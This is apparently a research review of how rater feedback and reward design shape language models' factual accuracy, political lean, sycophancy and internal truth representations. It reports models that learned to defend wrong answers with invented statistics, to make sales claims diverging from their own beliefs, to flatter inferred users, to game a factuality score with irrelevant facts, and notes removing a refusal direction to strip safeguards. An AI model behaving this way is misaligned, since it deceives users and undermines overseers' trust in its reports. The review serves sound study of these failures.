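The version with the fewest unsupported claims was also the least preferred. It had raised its score partly by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

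Adding the reward for overall quality largely fixed the loss of helpfulness. The final version made 23% more supported claims per answer than the original and about half as many unsupported ones, and the judge slightly preferred its answers. It kept most of the gain in accuracy, so the loss came from rewarding accuracy alone.

Chen and colleagues used an automated checker instead of human fact-checkers, who they estimated would cost about $4 per answer. The models may therefore have learned what satisfies the checker as well as what is true. To reduce that risk, the researchers used different models in the checker for training and for the final test. Both versions still relied on search results, so they could make the same errors when misleading pages dominate those results.

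Ordinary DPO treats each answer as a whole, so it also reinforces some false sentences in preferred answers and discourages some true sentences in rejected ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) reinforces only the correct sentences in preferred answers and discourages only the incorrect sentences in rejected ones.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead builds on the idea that most of a model's knowledge comes from its original training. Its method aims to make the tuned model express as much of the base model's knowledge as possible without going beyond it. That should discourage the invented details that Lin and colleagues saw. It does little to help when the base model is confidently wrong, since agreeing with the base model would preserve the error.

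### What decides the direction of the effect

Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. They trained the same models with the same procedure but rewarded only correct outputs. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. This time, correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards.

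The reward therefore caused most of the damage in the main experiment, not reinforcement learning itself. The control also shows why developers may find the wrong reward attractive. In the reading task, the correctness reward did not depend on the model's explanations, which were often unconvincing, and evaluators frequently said they were unsure. A company that measured progress by approval could have chosen the more misleading model over the more accurate one.

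Rater feedback can work like the reward in the control if raters can recognise the true answer and prefer it. With the shopping assistant, that condition held only when the product had the feature, and the assistant's reports improved in exactly those cases.

Training that improves a model's accuracy in one subject may not improve it in another. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained extensively on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, made unsupported claims 55.3% of the time in long factual answers. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that reasoning training, did so 45.0% of the time. They suspect that the training neglected factual accuracy, although the two models may also differ in other ways.

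Accuracy gains also depend on what information the model already has. In the biography experiment by Lin and colleagues, both sets of preferences favoured accurate answers, but only the set with answers written from memory made the model more accurate. Preference tuning mostly selects among answers a model can already write, so when the model lacks the information, a developer may get better results by rewarding answers that acknowledge the gap or by letting the model consult documents when it answers.

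Fact-checking programs miss some errors, and even training on labels that mark statements as true or false can give a model a political slant. If a program accepted a flawed trial as evidence that the sleep supplement works, training on its verdicts would make the chatbot more likely to repeat that claim, while the chatbot's measured accuracy went up.

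## Whether changing the raters replaces one bias with another

A developer who finds that raters reward the wrong answers can hire different people, buy ratings from professionals, have an AI system rate the answers, or train on labels that mark statements as true or false. Any of these could correct a model's errors or give it new ones. To show that one bias has replaced another, researchers have to change only the raters or the labels, and use an independent check to rule out that the model moved closer to the evidence.

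Most research on this question is about politics, where there is often no independent way to check which answer is right. Researchers can measure whether a model favours higher taxes, for example, but they have no correct answer to compare it with. Many studies can therefore show whether a model's slant changed, but not whether the model became more accurate.

### A political slant in models trained on facts

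In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, without using ordinary preferences. They then tested whether those models favoured one side in politics.

For the test, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. They told it to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic for each pair, and to keep style and length as similar as possible. In one pair, the left-leaning statement called for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one called for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. The researchers counted a reward model as leaning left or right if it gave that side's statements a higher average score.

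Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, all leaned left. The larger models leaned further, but they also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

For the truth-trained models, the researchers used Pythia, a family of base models whose training text is public. They trained three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, separately on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), FEVER (facts from Wikipedia), and 4,000 simple true and false statements written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model gave left-leaning statements the higher average score, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

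Political content in the datasets does not explain this. Fulay and colleagues searched for political keywords and read the examples they found, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 examples about climate change, for instance, and TruthfulQA had 77 about the economy. They removed this material before training the models. A separate GPT-3.5 search of 1,000 examples from each dataset also found very little political content.

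The reward models' political leanings could have come from writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used the word "not" more often, a model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing it. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that could use only sequences of up to three words. When trained on the statements by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier leaned much as the reward models did, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its leanings had no clear relationship to those of the reward models, so obvious verbal cues are an unlikely explanation there. The reward models could still have picked up something subtler, such as an academic tone.

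The lean varied a great deal by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a baseline lean and an adjustment for each topic, and the sum of the two shows which side's statements a model scored higher. For the ordinary reward models on taxation, the sum is −0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125, so right-leaning statements scored higher. The adjustment for immigration was also positive, at 0.167, but too small to cancel the baseline, so left-leaning statements still scored higher.

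| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.538 | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Income inequality | −0.383 | −0.072 |
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Gun control | −0.715 | −0.045 |
| Infrastructure | −1.082 | −0.037 |
| Minimum wage | −0.599 | −0.014 |
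| Animal rights | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Higher education | −0.873 | +0.013 |
| Healthcare | −0.544 | +0.017 |
| Education | −0.411 | +0.023 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |

*Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher, and positive numbers that right-leaning ones did. The two columns use different reward scales.*

The ordinary reward models favoured the left on 14 of the 15 topics. The truth-trained models favoured it on 10, but several of their sums are too close to zero to indicate a direction. They lean left on average, though describing them as "left-leaning" is misleading on the death penalty.

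### Why truth labels might produce a lean

The truth-trained models may have leaned left on climate change because the left-leaning statements were more accurate, as some political positions on the subject conflict with the scientific evidence. Accuracy is a weaker explanation for labor unions, where the models leaned more than three times as far left, because whether unions deserve support is largely a question of values. Many of the pairs contain no factual claim to check, such as one that sets equal rights for LGBTQ+ people against a traditional definition of marriage. A better test would use factual claims with known answers, including many where the claim popular on the left is false.

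The test statements may also have been at fault, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them. When Fulay and colleagues had a small Google model classify the statements, it rated the left-leaning ones 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes expressed a conservative idea, such as parental choice in early education, in language more typical of the left. This mismatch between the two sides would probably make a political lean harder to detect rather than create one.

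The best-supported explanation is that the models had absorbed political associations before they saw any truth labels. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used AI classifiers to estimate the politics of several training collections, including Pythia's. The classifiers labelled 4.46% of the documents in Pythia's collection left-leaning and 1.75% right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (0.88), and most base models already showed the pattern.

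A reward model that learns to recognise true statements might therefore also learn to favour the kind of text where it has usually seen them. If that text leans left, the reward model will too. This is a conjecture, because a correlation over eight issues cannot establish a cause. Researchers could test it by training copies of the same models with the true and false labels shuffled at random. If the copies leaned left to the same degree, the truth labels would not be responsible.

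A controlled experiment shows that a starting model's values can survive preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten public reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love".

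The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further tests, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference between the two families. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that many comparisons. Two public reward models trained by another method, which preserves more of the starting model, still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons.

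These results concern values, not factual claims, but they matter for any plan to replace raters. The shared data did bring the two families closer together, so raters can partly overwrite what a model starts with. But experts are expensive, and only a few thousand comparisons from them may leave much of the starting model's slant in place. A developer might then blame the experts for a bias the model already had.

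*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) complicates the finding of a left-leaning bias. Elle tested seven public reward models, including UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model that Fulay and colleagues had also used. She or he converted each model's scores for possible survey answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and matched people with strong political views on either side less well.

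The two methods measure different things, so both results can be right. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two opposing statements. Elle compared a model's spread of answers with those of different groups, and a model that scores every option similarly will resemble a group whose members disagree with one another. Elle's study is therefore not a replication of the result for truth-trained models. That result still needs to be replicated with different base models and with political statements written by people.

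### Models trained on different people's ratings

If raters pass on their opinions, a model should agree more with people like its raters after training. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for this change in nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They took 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and scored how closely the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers matched the way each of 60 demographic groups had answered. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

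| Group | OpenAI base model | OpenAI tuned model | AI21 base model | AI21 tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

*The models are davinci, text-davinci-003, j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta.*

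OpenAI's base model best matched the views of moderates and people on low incomes, while its tuned model best matched those of liberals and people on high incomes. AI21's tuned model still best matched the views of moderates and people on low incomes, so training on human feedback does not always produce this shift.

The OpenAI model's scores also fell for every group in the table. It usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas people in any group disagree. Its answers implied, for example, that over 99% of people approved of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues found that it reproduced the most common answers among liberals and moderates but lost the variety of answers within those groups. The formula for the tuned model predicts this kind of exaggeration, such as the 60% preference among two groups of raters that became a 98% preference in the model.

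The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. Hardly any of the contractors were 65 or older, and the tuned models matched that age group poorly. But the base models, which had no rater feedback, also matched it poorly. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. Their comparison reflects every change between the base and tuned models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the raters' opinions.

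A model's political answers can shift after training for reasons other than the politics of the training data. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Both copies' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways, with no clear lean to the left or right. Someone who tested only the coastal copy could easily have attributed the change to coastal values. Researchers therefore need to compare models trained by two different pools of raters, as well as comparing a model before and after training.

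*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on three political tests, but their answers shifted considerably when the prompt identified the person asking as a conservative Republican. Part of the lean may therefore be sycophancy towards the sort of person a model associates with such tests. New raters who made a model less sycophantic could change its test results without teaching it new political opinions.

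In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the rater pool itself. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Raters judged each answer's toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness and two other qualities on a five-point scale. Conservatives rated answers as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did.

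The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on white raters' ratings scored almost 5 points higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. Training affected only the quality that the raters had judged. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, did not measurably change emotional awareness.

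This is good evidence that changing only the raters can change a model, though by a modest amount. It doesn't show which raters were better. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If it scores emotional awareness more as liberal raters would than as conservative raters would, the copies trained by liberals would score higher for that reason alone.

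How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether men or women had supplied them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.229 for training on each answer's average rating and 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. When they kept only unanimous ratings, the reduction was 0.039, probably in part because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which left little data. A developer who recruits a diverse pool of raters could therefore lose much of their influence by taking a majority vote.

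These experiments measured opinions, values and tone, but none tested whether changing the raters made a model's factual claims more or less accurate. Researchers could test this with Ali and colleagues' design by having raters from each group compare answers about crime rates, vaccines or the sleep supplement, then checking the trained models' claims against the evidence.

### Professional ratings of news outlets

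A developer could have professionals judge sources instead of changing the mix of ordinary raters. NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news outlets against nine published criteria, and it offers its data to AI developers. Kane and McCoole (2023), in *Why the 'Wisdom of the Crowd' Can't Make Generative AI Safe*, make the company's case against relying on ordinary raters for news. They argue that people tend to believe reports that fit their politics, and that many contractors who train chatbots are underpaid and have little training in judging news.

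Kane and McCoole show more clearly that chatbots repeat false stories than that NewsGuard can solve the problem. In early 2023, NewsGuard's analysts prompted chatbots to repeat 100 false stories from the company's own database. ChatGPT repeated 80 of them when running on GPT-3.5 and all 100 on GPT-4, while Google's Bard repeated 76. NewsGuard did not compare the same model before and after training on its ratings. Kane and McCoole cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used NewsGuard data, as a success, but they support this with a journalist's favourable description. They also work for NewsGuard, which profits if developers distrust crowd raters.

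One study Kane and McCoole quote found that crowd ratings "provide some information on news quality", although the ratings were limited and varied widely. That is compatible with Pennycook and Rand's finding that large crowds can tell mainstream outlets from hyperpartisan ones. Kane and McCoole accept that ordinary raters could judge an answer about scrambling eggs. The disagreement is about whether the crowd is good enough to judge contested news, where a rater's political loyalties matter more and a false story may be unfamiliar.

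Professional ratings could reduce two biases of ordinary raters: political loyalty and distrust of outlets they have never heard of. But a model would then reflect the company's view of what makes an outlet trustworthy. Kane and McCoole call the criteria apolitical, though that depends on how analysts apply them. Agreement among the analysts would not prove the ratings unbiased, since people with the same training can share a bias. A stronger test would be to have people with different politics apply the criteria independently, then compare their ratings with each outlet's record of factual errors.

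A rater cannot tell from an outlet's rating, even a perfectly fair one, whether a particular article is right. A model trained to trust a respected journal might cite the journal's small, misleading trial of the supplement with more confidence. If several developers bought the same ratings, their chatbots would share any mistakes in them, and users could not catch those mistakes by asking a second one.

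### AI systems as raters

An AI rater costs far less than a journalist and can judge millions of answers. But a single AI rater has the same tendencies in every comparison, so its errors may not cancel out as independent human errors can.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such habits: favouring answers that are long, formatted as lists, full of jargon, flattering or vague. For each habit, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in the relevant feature. Three people then chose between the versions, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose AI systems (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

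Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The researchers had deliberately exaggerated the feature in one version of each pair, so these rates don't measure how often AI raters and people disagree about ordinary answers.

Jargon can make an answer look expert without making it more accurate. Vague claims are hard to prove wrong, so a rater who favours them makes a model's errors harder to catch. Saying that the supplement "supports healthy sleep" claims much less than saying how many minutes faster people fell asleep in a trial. A model trained on such a rater's feedback could make fewer false statements while telling users less.

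The general-purpose systems were especially likely to prefer the more sycophantic answer, choosing it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Many questions in this test invited agreement with an opinion, for example about modern art, so the result does not directly measure tolerance of false claims. Still, a developer who replaced human raters with one of these systems to reduce sycophancy would probably increase it.

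Some of the reward models' tendencies apparently came from people. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On the altered pairs, the correlation between a feature and preferences, averaged over the five features, was 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. A slight tendency in past human choices may have become stronger in the reward model, even though the people in this study mildly disliked the same features.

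Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as the worse answer. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. People can be wrong too, so closer agreement with them isn't a measure of accuracy.

Like human raters, the reward models that may replace them can be biased against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, which makes its results easier to interpret. It compared direct answers with versions that began by admitting uncertainty. A sensible reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it admits doubt, but all five scored the direct version higher. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

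The same study has the clearest example of overcorrection. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. An older reward model was close to guessing when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Later developers trained newer models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and several of these models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

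Because the answers are known, this test can show that both habits lead to errors, which studies of political opinion cannot do. It doesn't establish that changing the data replaced one bias with another, because the older and newer models also differ in design. To attribute the reversal to the new data, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once on the original comparisons and once on the corrected ones.

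Fein and colleagues propose a correction that does not require new ratings. To correct how a reward model scores uncertainty, they calculated the difference between its average internal activity for hedged answers and for direct ones, then removed that component from its activity before it produced a score. Afterwards, the models tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. The method also reduced the length bias without making the models less accurate. It did not work well for sycophancy, or for a tendency to score answers by how closely their style matched that of particular language models.

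AI raters may also have political biases. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Hernandes and Corsi in which GPT-4 leaned slightly left of human raters when it classified the politics of news sources. If a developer used such a system to judge which sources are neutral, the trained model could inherit the difference.

Telling an AI rater to take the view of a particular group doesn't reliably make its ratings match that group's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), researchers gave AI judges demographic profiles, such as that of a Black woman, and compared their ratings with those of real people from the group. The profile tended to push all of a judge's ratings in one direction, whichever group it described. This helped with politeness, because the judges had started out too harsh, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people.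 For offensiveness, the judges whose ratings rose most also moved furthest from the group they were meant to represent. A developer who used such profiles to simulate a diverse pool of raters could end up with the same shifted ratings from each profile.

### Balance and debate

Some developers may care less about whose views a model reflects than about whether it treats both sides alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes an AI judge that rewards political balance directly. The judge uses a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer to place the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer in the middle earns a reward of 4, one a step to either side earns 2, and one at either end earns 1. The judge also scores helpfulness, so that a model cannot do well with an empty answer.

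Rewarding answers that fall midway between two reference answers removes any incentive to favour one party, but it introduces a preference for the midpoint. On a question of values, that may be what a developer wants. On a factual question where the evidence supports one side, an accurate answer would receive a lower reward than a compromise between the two. The midpoint also depends on the reference answers, so if one is more extreme than the other, the supposedly neutral position moves towards it.

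A politically balanced crowd has a similar weakness. Balance prevents the larger party from outvoting the smaller, and Allen, Arechar and colleagues found that balanced groups of ordinary people did well in comparisons with professional fact-checkers. But suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of one party's supporters choose the true answer to a question and only 20% of the other's do. A balanced pool would choose it 45% of the time. Under the formula for the tuned model, with a β of 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the true one only about 12% of the time. If all the raters came from the better-informed party, the same model would give the true answer more than 99% of the time. The parties' positions could be reversed on another question, so a developer can't solve the problem by choosing one party's supporters as its raters.

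Menick and colleagues suggested debate for GopherCite, in which a second AI system argues against an answer. Debate changes what raters see rather than who the raters are, so it could correct errors that a new rater pool would repeat. Neither liberals nor conservatives are likely to know about the larger trials of the sleep supplement, for example, but the second system could bring them up.

Raters may reward the better debater even when that side is wrong. Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to defend wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, and a system trained to win debates has the same incentive. An opponent can expose an invented statistic if the rater can check the source. A misleading choice of real studies is harder to expose, because both sides can quote genuine evidence and the rater has to decide how much each study counts. Debate would therefore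 improve accuracy only where a true answer is easier to defend than a false one to a rater with limited time and knowledge.

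## Whether training changes what a model represents or only what it says

A chatbot that begins to recommend the sleep supplement after training may now represent the claim that it works as true, or it may only have learned that raters like to hear it. The recommendation would look the same either way, but the remedy would differ. A new prompt or a little more training might remove a habit of speech. A changed belief would also affect answers that never mention the supplement's benefits, such as a bedtime plan for someone who takes it. "Belief" here means an internal state that guides many of a model's answers, and it doesn't imply a conscious opinion.

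### How to find a truth direction

A language model processes a sentence in a series of steps called *layers*, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word. These numbers are the model's internal activity. To find a *truth direction*, researchers feed the model statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The otter is a mammal" and "The tuna is a mammal". They record the activity at the end of each statement in one layer, average it for each group and subtract:

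t = average activity on true statements − average activity on false statements

The result, t, points from the centre of the false group to the centre of the true one. To classify a new statement, researchers multiply the model's activity on that statement by t, number by number, and add up the products. A high total counts as "true". The new statements should be about different subjects, because otherwise the direction might reflect the subject matter of the original statements rather than their truth. Du and colleagues therefore calculated each direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

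Successful classification shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it when it answers. A second test is to change the model's activity and see whether the answer changes. Du and colleagues asked the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, called Instruct, whether Paris is in France. It answered "true" with near-certainty, but when they subtracted the truth direction from its activity, it answered "false" with near-certainty. Adding the direction changed its answer on whether Paris is in China from "false" to "true".

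### The base model's direction in later versions

If post-training reorganised how a model represents truth, a truth direction found in the base model should work poorly in the post-trained model. Du and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct version, which also had preference training. The table compares the Instruct model's own direction with the one from the base model.

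| Statements about | Classified correctly, own direction | Classified correctly, base direction | Flipping effect, own direction | Flipping effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
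| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

*A flipping effect of 0 means that the answers did not move, and 1 means that they moved all the way to the opposite answer.*

In the Instruct model, the base model's direction classified statements better than the Instruct model's own on three of the six subjects and flipped answers at least as well on five. Results were similar for the version with only supervised fine-tuning and for Mistral 7B, a model from another company. On cities, the base model's direction classified 81.1% of statements correctly in the base model and 95.9% in the Instruct model. So post-training may have made true and false statements about cities easier to tell apart along a direction that already existed.

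Du and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran a model on the false statement, but replaced its activity at one word and one layer with the activity from the true statement. If the model then leaned towards "true", that spot carried relevant information. They repeated this for every word and layer to produce a map. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher.

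The researchers could almost always copy activity from a base model into its post-trained versions successfully, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently preserved the old representations of these facts and added new ones that the base model could not use. Training may therefore change what a model represents, even if the old representations survive.

Du and colleagues also calculated a *refusal direction* in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from the Instruct model left them at 95%. Differences between averages can therefore reveal changes from post-training, which makes the stability of the truth direction more convincing.

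The result still can't isolate the effect of preference training. The version with only supervised fine-tuning came from the open Tülu 3 project and the Instruct version came from Meta, so they differ in more than the use of raters' preferences.

A more serious limitation is that the statements are simple. No rater is likely to reward the claim that a giraffe is a crustacean, so preference training was unlikely to change how the model represents it. The supplement claim differs because raters may consistently favour one side of a dispute. Training on their ratings could then change where the claim falls along the model's truth direction, from false to true or the reverse, without changing the direction itself.

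The direction may also track what people generally accept rather than what is true. The two coincide on simple statements, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues described with their two reporters. Researchers would need to include popular misconceptions and little-known truths to tell them apart. The study also did not measure source credibility, since none of its statements came with a source whose reliability the model had to judge.

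### When answers change but internal signals stay

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have the same base model but different post-training. It looks at *attention heads*, the components that carry information between words, and identifies those involved in both sycophantic agreement and lying. The proportion of these shared heads was nearly the same in both models, although sycophantic agreement was about ten times rarer in the newer one.

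A second pair of models changed in the opposite direction. Zephyr 7B, made from Mistral 7B using DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as its predecessor, but the correlation measuring the overlap between the two behaviours only went from 0.846 to 0.848. Post-training can greatly increase or reduce agreement with users while much of the mechanism behind it stays the same. But overlap between components is a coarse measure, and it could stay constant even if a model came to represent a particular false claim as true.

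*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, although the training used checkable rewards instead of rater feedback. Reinforcement learning drove some models to give the same verdict every time. A probe fitted before this training and left unchanged could still detect differences in the models' internal state that no longer appeared in their answers.

A new probe fitted after training can show that the information is still somewhere in the model, while an old probe that still works unchanged shows that the information is also in roughly the same form. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2026 study by Nabi in which newly fitted probes remained accurate after reinforcement learning, but their direction had rotated. Du and colleagues' finding of a stable direction may therefore not apply to every kind of training.

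### Direct answers and sales talk

*Machine Bullshit* approaches the question by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. It takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to say the opposite. The researchers turned this idea into an index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

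Here r is the correlation between a model's belief in a statement, as a probability from 0 to 1, and its claim, scored 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if the model denies it. If claims closely follow beliefs, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. If the model consistently lies, r is near −1, so the index is again near 0. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs.

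In the shopping experiment, RLHF aimed at user satisfaction raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665. The correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims therefore shrank from about 0.62 to 0.34. Differences in belief accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in claims before RLHF and 11% afterwards.

*Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model becomes not so much confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it". The project page goes further and says the AI doesn't become confused at all. The paper's measure supports part of this interpretation.

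One difficulty is that the index measures "belief" by the model's answers, not its internal activity. The researchers asked the model directly whether a product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered options and recorded the probability of "yes". The index therefore compares a direct reply with what the model says in a sales conversation. A gap between them still shows that the model can give one answer when asked plainly and another when talking to a shopper. But in many scenarios the assistant's instructions included the product details, so the model could look up the answer. The result may not carry over to facts a model learned in training, such as those about the supplement.

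A rise in the index also doesn't show whether the model's claims or its beliefs changed. If RLHF had made the model's direct replies inaccurate and left its sales talk accurate, the correlation between them would have fallen too. The sales talk did become less accurate, as the association between the product information and the model's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. To show that the beliefs remained accurate, researchers would need to compare the direct replies with the product information before and after RLHF.

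Even if the beliefs were sound, a higher index could mean that a model is more eager to make positive claims rather than more indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model considers ten products, and its probabilities that each has the feature are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If it claims the feature whenever the probability is above 50%, the index is 0.13. If it lowers its threshold and claims the feature for every product except the 5% one, the index rises to 0.48, even though its beliefs still completely determine its claims.

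Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Across the three controlled sets of scenarios, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature 40% of the time before RLHF and 83% of the time after. The trained model still made the claim more often when it was true than when it was false, as did the older Llama 2 7B (94.5% against 70.9%). A lower standard for saying yes explains these results about as well as indifference to the truth does. Under either explanation, RLHF changed what the models claimed about products, but it need not have changed their grasp of the facts nearly as much.

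### Confidence on the inside and in words

Changes in confidence are harder to classify as changes in what a model represents or only in what it says, because training can alter both the probabilities a model gives to its answers and the words it uses to describe its certainty. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report as early evidence that post-training changes a model's confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that Llama 3.1 8B was much worse calibrated after post-training, although its truth direction hardly moved.

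Du and colleagues tested whether *entropy neurons* cause the change in confidence. These units make a model's probabilities more concentrated or more spread out without changing which answer is most likely. Of the ten strongest candidates in each model, base Llama 3.1 8B shared eight with the Instruct version and all ten with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The shared neurons had almost the same properties. Entropy neurons therefore don't explain the change, and Du and colleagues leave the cause open.

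Reward models prefer confident answers, which probably causes some of the overconfidence in language models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes two remedies for models that state their confidence as a number. One trains the reward model further to prefer high confidence in answers that raters chose and low confidence in answers that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning, so that high confidence raises the score only when the answer is good. A stated confidence of 50% has no effect on the score.

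Both remedies rely on raters or a reward model to identify good answers. If raters consistently choose the wellness site's claim about the supplement, the first remedy would train the reward model to give high scores to confident statements of that claim. The chatbot's confidence would then reflect the raters' approval instead of its own accuracy.

When an independent answer key exists, developers can train a model with a penalty that is lowest when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One such penalty is the *Brier score*, a standard measure in weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one type of question. If it states 90% confidence, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it states 60%, the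 penalty falls to 0.24, the lowest possible unless its answers improve. Raters who dislike doubt would instead push the model to overstate its confidence.

A model trained with such a penalty might merely report a signal it already had. *Honesty Is a Race* describes 2026 work by Shi and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know". Probes could still separate questions the models could answer from those they couldn't, even when the probes were fitted on the base model. In that case, training affected whether the models admitted ignorance more than it affected their internal signal of it.

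### A probe that missed wrong answers

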